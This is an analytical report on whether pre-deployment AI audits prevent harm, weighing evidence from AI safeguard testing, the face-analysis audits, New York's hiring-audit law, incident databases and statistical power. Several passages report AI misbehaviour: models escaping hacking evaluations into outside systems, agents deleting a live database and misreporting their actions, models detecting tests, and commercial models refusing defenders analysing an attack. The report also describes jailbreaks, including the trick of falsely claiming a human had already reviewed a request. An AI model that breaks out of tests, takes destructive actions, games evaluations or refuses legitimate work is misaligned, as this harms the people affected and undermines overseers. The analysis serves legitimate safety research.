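Both institutes also tested Anthropic's filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers could get past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched this flaw, and after another attack it redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. But the institutes found vulnerabilities both before and after release, and Anthropic doesn't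 specify which ones it fixed before launch.

In June 2026 four private organisations started testing the safeguards for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that it addressed all their findings before the July launch. AISI also tested the safeguards, and in every round it found "universal jailbreaks", often within hours. These are ways of getting a model to comply with many different prohibited requests. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Blocking a few jailbreaks may prevent little harm if many others exist and an attacker needs only one.

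Someone also has to check that a repair works. AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept it from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best performers, which combine model refusals with other safeguards. Repeating the test after launch would show whether users got a safer version.

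Most of these accounts come from developers, who are more likely to publicise a finding they fixed than one they ignored. This bias is the opposite of the one in the sample of 43 hacked DeFi projects. The AI cases show that outside findings can lead to repairs before release, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### Would the developer have found the flaw anyway?

OpenAI ran its own search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's changes reduced this to zero. AISI still found other universal jailbreaks in every round, so OpenAI's own search probably would not have caught all of them before launch.

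But AISI had help that real attackers don't get. It could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that screens conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see immediately whether a filter had flagged an attempt. OpenAI had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts during the 2025 tests. Attackers might therefore never have discovered some of the flaws AISI found, and repairing those flaws would have prevented no harm.

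Without the audit, a developer might still have found the flaw later, perhaps after the first incident. In that case, the audit prevents only the harm that would have occurred before the later repair. If attackers would have used the flaw twice a month, and the developer would have repaired it three months after launch, finding and repairing it before launch prevents six incidents.

Developers could measure part of this by having their own testers and the outside auditors work separately and record their findings before comparing them. If the developer's team finds 40 flaws and the auditors find 20, of which 15 are on both lists, the audit found 5 flaws that the team missed. The audit's true contribution could be smaller if the team would have found some of those 5 with more time, or larger if the developer ignores its own team's findings until an outsider confirms them.

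A recent change at Anthropic could provide further evidence. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If AISI tests the model later and quickly finds serious flaws, that would suggest Anthropic misses some without AISI's help. Those flaws may have caused little harm in the meantime, because only selected US organisations can use the model.

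### Do repairs last?

A developer can undo a repair by accident when it trains its next model. OpenAI tests how its models respond to severe biology requests without the filters used in the finished product. In its published results for GPT-5.6, unsafe responses fell from 10.0% for GPT-5.2 to 3.9% for GPT-5.4, then rose to 4.2% for GPT-5.5 and 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters may have stopped many such responses from reaching users. GPT-5.6 Sol was also much less likely than GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless biology requests, so some of the increase may reflect a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

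The best way to check whether repairs have lasted is to repeat the attacks that exposed the flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the new model against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. Publishing the result for each earlier jailbreak would let outsiders calculate what share of repairs last from one model to the next.

A repair that makes an attack harder but not impossible can still prevent harm, because the extra effort will deter some attackers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The 40-fold difference doesn't show how much of the improvement came from audits, since developers also strengthen safeguards on their own.

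### How an audit can increase harm

An audit can cause harm directly if the test goes wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models went beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside evaluators. An audit can also change how people behave afterwards, which may cancel out some or all of the benefit.

An audit can give false reassurance, because a more skilled user may get a model to do something dangerous that the auditor couldn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example involving GPT-4 Turbo. In one test, the model exploited only 5% of software vulnerabilities of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the danger.

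A good report can also attract more users, and 19% more use cancels out a 16% cut in harm per use (1 ÷ 0.84 = 1.19).

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. An AI developer with better safeguards might release a more capable model or release its models more widely.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose a developer chooses how capable to make a model, c, and has safeguards of strength s. The chance of a disaster is c/s. The developer gains c if there is no disaster and loses L if there is one, so its expected gain is:

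c(1 − c/s) − L(c/s)

If s is greater than L, the developer does best by choosing c = (s − L)/2, and the chance of a disaster is then:

c/s = (1 − L/s)/2

With L = 2 and s = 4, the developer chooses a capability of 1 and accepts a 25% chance of a disaster. An audit that doubles the strength of the safeguards to 8 would cut the chance to 12.5% if capability stayed at 1. But the developer now does best with a capability of 3, which raises the chance to 37.5%.

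These numbers are deliberately extreme, and the result depends on the developer being able to raise capability without limit. If capability can't exceed 1, the audit halves the risk. The model therefore shows that stronger safeguards could increase risk, but not that they usually do.

Developers consider safeguards when deciding what to release. OpenAI used an internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards in deciding that the models were safe enough for general use. Two months later, it strengthened its safeguards again and broadly released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. This is consistent with risk compensation, but competition might have led OpenAI to release equally capable models even with weaker safeguards.

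A developer that knows an auditor's prompts can train its model to handle those prompts without making it safer in general. Suppose the model's failure rate falls from 20% to 5% on the auditor's prompts, but only to 15% on new ones. The improvement on new prompts is then only a third of what the audit measured. When testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reduced this problem by taking half the prompts in some of its jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that it had not used in training.

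New prompts don't help if the model detects the test and behaves better because of it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, so good behavior in the simulation is less likely to result from the model detecting a test.

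### Combining the evidence

Good evidence about just one step can rule out a large benefit. If the flaws that developers repair account for only a tenth of the harm from all the flaws auditors report, the findings can't prevent more than a tenth of that harm, however skilled the auditors are.

Showing that the benefit is large is much harder, because the uncertainty about each step multiplies. Suppose auditors find between 30% and 70% of harmful flaws, developers repair between 40% and 80% of those, and between 60% and 95% of the repairs last. Audits could then lead to lasting repairs of between 7% and 53% of harmful flaws. None of the studies above measures any of these three percentages for real flaws in AI models. They show only that auditors find some serious flaws that developers had missed, and that developers repair some of them before release.

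Even with perfect records of findings and repairs, researchers would have to assume how much harm each flaw would have caused, when the developer would have repaired it anyway, and whether the audit led to bolder releases or more use. The overall result of a lottery would reflect all three, but it wouldn't explain why audits had worked or failed. Trial organisers should therefore record each step as well. If deeper audits made no difference, the records could show whether auditors had missed the important flaws or developers had left them unrepaired.

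## What the record of AI audits shows so far

Researchers have looked for effects of audits and similar checks in face-analysis software, hiring algorithms, a database of AI incidents and self-driving cars. None of these studies assigned audits at random, and none isolates the effect of pre-deployment evaluation on harm. The oldest study is probably the most informative.

### Companies named in a face-analysis audit

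In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether somebody is a man or a woman. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++. They published the results in February 2018 as *Gender Shades* and named the companies. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

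The gap in the table is the software's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |
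| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and by August 2018 each made fewer errors than either of the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos. But nobody had run this test on those two in 2017, so we can't calculate a difference-in-differences.

The named companies' gaps shrank by 22 points on average. The unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, still had an average gap of 27 points in 2018, so they would have had to start with a gap of about 49 to improve as much. A gap that large means getting the worst-served group wrong about half the time, which is what guessing would produce. None of the named companies was nearly that bad, so they very probably improved more than the unnamed ones.

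It is less certain that the audit caused this. With only five companies, one firm's plans make a large difference, and the three companies named in the audit might have been about to replace weak software anyway. The two comparison companies weren't typical either. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after it emerged that Amazon was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. If Kairos improved its software in response, the comparison understates the audit's effect. The best evidence that the audit mattered is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

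The improvement is also in accuracy on one set of photographs, not in harm. Police who use face recognition to identify a suspect rely on matching one face to another, which is a different task from gender classification. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task outsiders had publicly audited at both companies. This may mean that companies fix only what auditors test.

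A company's own retest can also produce better results than an outsider's. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job candidates. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

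The audits report impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8 (40% ÷ 50%). US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and doesn't require employers to fix anything.

Few employers have published an audit. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

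These low figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion or overrides other evidence, such as a recruiter's opinion, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

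One employer reported that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This effect of the law may be common, but a study of published audits would miss it. It's also unclear whether applicants were better off with whatever replaced the tools.

The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. Among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one violation, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to a Comptroller's bulletin reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, so those employers were the least likely to get caught.

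The audits that employers publish look good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search for published audits began.

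Employers have a financial reason to hide poor results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day ($547,500 a year), but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal regulators win a much larger case.

This selection makes the published audits nearly useless for measuring progress. Suppose employers audit 200 tools, half of which are bad (a ratio below 0.8), and publish 40% of the good results and 2% of the bad ones. Readers see 40 good audits and 2 bad ones, or about 5% bad. If employers then repair half of the bad tools and publish at the same rates, readers see 60 good audits and 1 bad one. The share of bad tools has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the share among published audits has only fallen from about 5% to about 2%.

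Even a ratio published in good faith can be wrong, because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also advances 4 of 40 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 40 are women, the true ratio is 0.7 (49 of 140, or 35%, divided by 50%). Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data like these could often hide a ratio below 0.8. They also found employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a before-and-after comparison requires a saved copy of the old audit.

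Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. Better enforcement might not settle the question. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency that has become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner. If the agency also enforces the hiring law more aggressively, employers with poor results may have to publish them, and the average published ratio could get worse while hiring becomes fairer. Researchers could learn more by sending matched applications to employers inside and outside the city, whether or not those employers have published results.

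### Incidents that organisations found themselves

Auditors often recommend better monitoring, so evidence that monitoring prevents harm would support audits indirectly. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. It uses automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had followed various rules, including Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release.

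Organisations detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and journalists, users, regulators and others found the remaining 456. Of the 24, 87.5% fully or partly met Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of monitoring from that of carefulness. They add that the database probably omits many incidents that organisations found and fixed in private, so the 24 may not be typical of internally detected incidents.

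A more basic problem is that the study's measure of compliance is partly circular. Its coding table lists the evidence for Article 72 as "Detection method + monitoring keywords", but detection method is also what separates the 24 incidents found internally from the 456. Finding an incident internally therefore counts towards compliance by definition, although it can't have been enough on its own, because 3 of the 24 still failed. The p-value (below 0.001) rules out chance as an explanation, but not this circularity.

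The study makes the same comparison for a voluntary American framework, where the coding table doesn't mention detection method. The gap is smaller, with 95.8% of internally detected incidents showing high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others. This comparison may still be partly circular, because a report about an incident that a company caught itself is more likely to contain words such as "monitoring".

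Even a better measure of compliance wouldn't show whether monitoring prevents harm, because the database leaves out incidents that monitoring prevented. The EU didn't adopt the AI Act until June 2024, so "compliance" in a 2021 incident can mean only that the reports describe something resembling what the law later required.

### Seventeen events in autonomous driving

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 events that might have changed how often self-driving cars cause incidents. The events were eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three launches. Regulatory actions put outside pressure on developers, as audits do, but none of the events was a safety audit. The study compared the number of incidents in the six months before each event with the number in the six months after. None of the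 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The data, again from the AI Incident Database, contain 75 incidents in 128 months, or about 3.5 in a typical half-year, which is too few to reliably detect an effect. If a new rule halved that to 1.8, a test like this one would detect the change only about one time in ten, even before the correction.

The design also has no comparison group, and some events overlap. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended testing within nine days. Abraham and colleagues list the crash and the suspension as separate events, but both happened in the same month, so their estimates are identical. They interpret the null results as a sign that companies respond quickly to crashes, so that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. That may be right about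 Uber, but the results would look much the same if the regulators' actions had achieved nothing, or if they had worked and the data were too sparse to show it.

Incident trends can differ sharply between data sources, as they did for Cruise, a robotaxi company that paused operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the AI Incident Database, incidents appear to rise after the pause, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage. In California's official records, Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none.

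Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days, and they also report how far the cars drive. Collision counts alone can mislead, since Cruise's collisions stopped mainly because its cars left the road rather than because they drove more safely. Collisions per mile would be a far better outcome measure for a study of audits than anything available for chatbots.

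### When limited capability keeps the risk low

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards prevented attacks only if some novice would have succeeded without them.

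METR's work on Anthropic raises the same difficulty. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer didn't intend. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

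If METR is right that models so far have not been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is very weak evidence that evaluations or safeguards work. Such models would not cause a catastrophe with an audit (Y₁ = 0) or without one (Y₀ = 0), so the audit has no effect on that outcome. Anthropic's clean record would then be due to its models' limits rather than its extensive testing.

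Capability is a confounder because it affects a model's risk as well as whether, and how thoroughly, the model gets audited. Suppose this year's models get a light evaluation and have a 1% risk of a serious incident. Next year's are more capable and would have a 6% risk with the same light evaluation, but developers allow much deeper audits, which halve it to 3%. Comparing the two years would suggest that deeper audits tripled the risk. To avoid this, an analyst would have to compare models of similar capability, and at the frontier there may be only two or three of those at any time.

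METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Bengio and colleagues also write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The clean record is a poor guide to later models because, as models become more capable, they lose the limits that METR thinks keep the risk low and may also become harder to test.

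### Evaluations that cause harm

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation that OpenAI ran without an outside evaluator. PostQuantum's *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity’s Mistakes* describes OpenAI running, inside its own systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

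Anthropic worked with Irregular, a security laboratory, on tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A misunderstanding between the two left the tests connected, and three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April 2026, but Anthropic found it only in July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review its own tests. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

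This damage belongs in Y₁, the harm a model causes if it is evaluated. If evaluating 100 models prevents five incidents after release but causes two during the tests, the net effect is three fewer incidents, though a dataset that starts on the release date would show five fewer. A study of all pre-deployment evaluation should include both companies' incidents, but a study of outside audits should leave out the one at OpenAI.

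The tests probably caused most of the harm, because they created the conditions in which it happened. PostQuantum notes that OpenAI's models were running with weaker refusals than usual and without the normal production controls. Anthropic's models had been given hacking tasks with an internet connection that nobody meant them to have. Some of the harm might have happened without the tests, since a model that can break out of a test environment might also do damage in ordinary internal use.

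The known cases are a minimum. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about three months, and a developer that has never reviewed its old test logs would have nothing to report. A study of OpenAI alone would also miss a benefit of its disclosure, which led Anthropic to discover its own incidents.

Safeguards can also do harm. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and used it to analyse about 17,600 of the attacker's actions in hours. If audits lead developers to make their models refuse more requests, the harm to defenders who have no such alternative counts against the audits.

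Much of the harm from testing looks avoidable. PostQuantum recommends blocking outside connections by default, having someone independent verify the block, and monitoring the models throughout each run. A hacking test against a realistic copy of a company's network can reveal nearly as much as one with a live connection, and a model that breaks out of the copy can't reach a real company.

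## How much rare harms and few developers can reveal

The study of self-driving cars had too few incidents to reliably detect even a halving of their rate. A study of frontier AI would have the same problem, because few companies release frontier models and serious harm is rare. Even if it assigned audits by lottery and counted every incident correctly, it could still be too small to show whether audits work.

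### How many releases a study needs

Suppose 10% of unaudited releases cause a serious incident, and audits halve that to 5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for n, the number of releases this takes in each group:

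n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with an audit, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The study needs about 435 releases in each group if the risks are 10% and 5%, and about 4,700 if they are 1% and 0.5%.

Developers release far fewer models than that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, a category that includes many models well below the frontier. The table shows how long a study would take if it could use all of them.

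| What the study has to detect | Releases in each group | Years at 95 releases a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fall from 10% to 1% | 100 | 2 |
| A fall from 10% to 5% | 435 | 9 |
| The same, if a fifth of those drawn refuse the audit | 720 | 15 |
| The same without refusals, at a 0.5% significance level | 740 | 16 |
| A fall from 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 99 |

The 0.5% level is the one that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims.

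A study limited to the largest models would take even longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that by the start of 2027 developers would have trained about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. Its lower and upper scenarios were about 10 and 80. It projected a total of 235 by 2030, about a quarter of the 870 releases needed to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

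Detecting the two halvings takes very different numbers of releases but almost the same number of incidents, about 65 to 70 across both groups. Adding thousands of releases that are very unlikely to cause harm therefore helps little.

When a study can't reach the required size, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating what power it would have. With one year's 95 releases, a study would have about a 15% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 10% to 5%. The smallest statistically significant reduction would be four incidents among unaudited releases and none among audited ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points, so any significant result in favour of audits would overstate a true benefit of 5 points.

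With only ten frontier releases in each group, a study would probably fail to detect the effect of audits even if they prevented every incident. With no incidents in the audited group, the difference would be statistically significant only if the unaudited group had at least five. If each unaudited release had a 10% chance of an incident, that would happen in about one in 600 studies.

### What a clean record can rule out

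Suppose n audited releases have caused no incidents. If each had a risk p, the chance of this record was (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 100 clean releases, the risk could still be about 3% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1% takes about 300 clean releases. The approximation is less accurate for small samples. After ten clean releases, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

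*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a risk of up to 28% per launch.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If a developer detects only half of its serious incidents, 100 releases with no detected incidents are compatible with a true risk of about 6%.

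### Why releases by one developer are not independent

The formulas above assume that each release is an independent trial. But releases by one developer often share a base model, safety filters and staff, so they are likely to have the same flaws or to all be safe.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of releases:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of releases per developer, and ρ measures how closely the outcomes of one developer's releases match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). OpenAI made 19 of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, and Google and Alibaba made another 23, so these three companies accounted for 44% of the total. If ρ were 0.2, OpenAI's 19 models would provide about as much information as four independent releases.

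Analysts also have some choice in how they count releases. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. An analyst who counted every variant separately could report a dozen releases with no recorded harm instead of one, without learning much more about the risk.

The problem is worst when a study compares audited developers with unaudited ones, because the number of developers then limits what the study can show. Choosing at random which of each developer's releases to audit works better, since the audited and unaudited releases share most of the developer's strengths and weaknesses. But auditing one release could also make the developer's other releases safer, which would hide part of the benefit.

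### What ten clean releases do show

A small record can make one answer more likely than another, even if it can't settle whether audits work. Suppose ten audited releases cause no incidents, and the usual risk is 10% per release. If audits halve the risk, the chance of this record is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. If audits do nothing, it is 0.90¹⁰, or 0.349. The record is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if audits halve the risk as if they do nothing. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability that audits halve the risk at 63%.

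If one of the ten releases had an incident, the odds would instead favour "audits do nothing" by 1.2 to 1. It would take 56 releases in a row without an incident to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of audits halving the risk. If the usual risk were 1%, ten releases without an incident would shift the odds to only 1.05 to 1.

None of these figures account for selection. If the audited developers were careful enough to have a 5% risk without an audit, then the chance of a clean record is also 0.599 if audits do nothing, and the ten releases provide no evidence either way.

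The record is somewhat stronger evidence against the idea that audits increase risk. If audits doubled the risk to 20%, the chance of ten clean releases would be 0.107, so this record is 3.2 times as likely if audits do nothing as it is if they double the risk.

### Measuring something more common

Researchers can learn faster from a surrogate outcome, a frequent event that they measure in place of a rare serious harm. If 60% of unaudited releases failed some test and audits halved that rate, a study would need only 42 releases in each group.

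One possible surrogate is a near miss. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of hospital guidelines, defines this as an unplanned event that could have caused injury or damage but didn't. An AI example would be an agent that tries to delete a company's database but lacks permission. The guidelines mention a well-known ratio from workplace safety of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and 1 major injury, but warn that this "law" began as an estimate. Even if the ratio held for AI, audits might not reduce near misses and major incidents in the same proportion. Near misses also go unrecorded more easily than disasters, so differences in monitoring would distort their counts more.

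### Replaying past incidents

An outside team can avoid the reporting problem by putting every new model through the same situations. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, which rebuilds reported incidents involving AI agents as offline simulations. Each simulation has a matched control that lacks only the hazard blamed for the incident. Because agents often misreport what they did, a program checks the final state of the simulated computer to determine whether harm occurred.

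One simulation is based on an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. The simulated agent has to fix a bug in software whose tests use the live database, so running the tests to check its work wipes the customer's records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

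Wang and colleagues built 108 such simulations of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, but in at most 1% of control sessions. Rerunning the set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, far less than an audit.

Replays can detect smaller effects than incident counts because they produce a failure rate for each model, not just a yes or no. The five models' rates had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If releases in general varied that much, the number needed in each group to detect a 5-point fall would be:

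n = 2 × 7² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 5² ≈ 31

A study that chose models for deeper audits by lottery could reach that number within a year if it covered all notable models. But the number assumes that releases are independent, so a real study would need more of them.

ROGUE-AI can also test fixes that an auditor might recommend. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the five models caused harm. But with this defence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in only 26% of sessions, compared with 40% without any defence.

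The results also suggest that developers share many weaknesses. Differences between the simulated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. A new hazard could therefore cause incidents at several developers at once, so even releases by different companies aren't fully independent.

A low failure rate in the replays doesn't prove a model is safe. The simulations cover only reported failures, and Wang and colleagues ran just ten of them in finished products. When they later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. That comparison covers only 63 simulations, partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others. The model might have done better or worse in those.

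### How a surrogate can improve while serious harm does not

Frequent failures and serious harms may have different causes. Suppose careless commands cause 90% of the failures in a test but 10% of serious harm, and deliberate deception by models causes the rest of both. An audit that halves the careless commands but leaves deception unchanged would reduce test failures by 45% and serious harm by 5%. Similarly, in DeFi, where a few hacks cause most of the losses, an audit could prevent many small thefts without reducing total losses much.

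ROGUE-AI's catalogue has an example of this mismatch. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in something it reads, such as a web page. It accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in ordinary use. In 62 of those 72, there was no attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 simulated sessions with untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection, but caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. A study that used resistance to prompt injection as its surrogate would have rated this model very safe.

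Developers can also train a model to pass a known test. Casper and colleagues describe how developers can stop a model from making openly harmful statements about a group of people while subtler biases remain. Wang and colleagues have published their simulations, so a fair test would need some new ones that are kept secret.

A 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. Scores on such a test could improve as models became more capable, even if the models also became more dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly argues that people often treat test scores as a proxy for real-world usefulness without enough evidence of a link.

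To validate a surrogate for serious harm, such as replay failures, researchers need to show that when an audit or safeguard reduces the surrogate, serious harm falls too. A correlation across developers isn't enough, because careful developers may have both fewer test failures and fewer serious incidents. A better test would combine several experiments, each with a different safeguard or type of audit, and check whether the changes that reduced replay failures most also reduced real incidents most.

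These experiments could count moderately serious incidents, such as lost data, because they are more common than catastrophes. OpenAI's deployment simulation already compares the misbehaviour forecast before release with the misbehaviour observed afterwards, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm. Even a surrogate measure that predicted data loss well might not predict catastrophes, which could have different causes.

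### Pooling developers and smaller products

For medical studies with too few patients, Hickey and colleagues also recommend combining data from several hospitals and counting several kinds of harm together. AI researchers could do both if developers agreed on what counts as a release, an audit and a serious incident. Counting different harms together works best when they are about equally serious, because otherwise many minor incidents could hide a change in the few serious ones.

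Researchers could also include smaller AI products, such as customer service agents and coding tools. There are far more of these, so a lottery could assign audits to thousands of them. This would provide good evidence on general questions, such as whether developers fix the problems auditors find, or whether auditors are more accurate when developers don't choose them.

A study of small products, such as customer service agents, would provide weaker evidence about frontier models, which can cause harms that those products can't. If a study combined 2,000 small products with 90 frontier models, 96% of its data would come from the small products. Researchers should therefore report the two groups separately, and combine them only to the extent that audits seem to work similarly in both.

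### How much proof does policy need?

Legislators have to decide whether to require audits long before any study can count enough serious incidents to tell whether audits reduce harm. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warn that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. To improve the evidence, they want research on the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, a register of capable models, and reports of harm after release.

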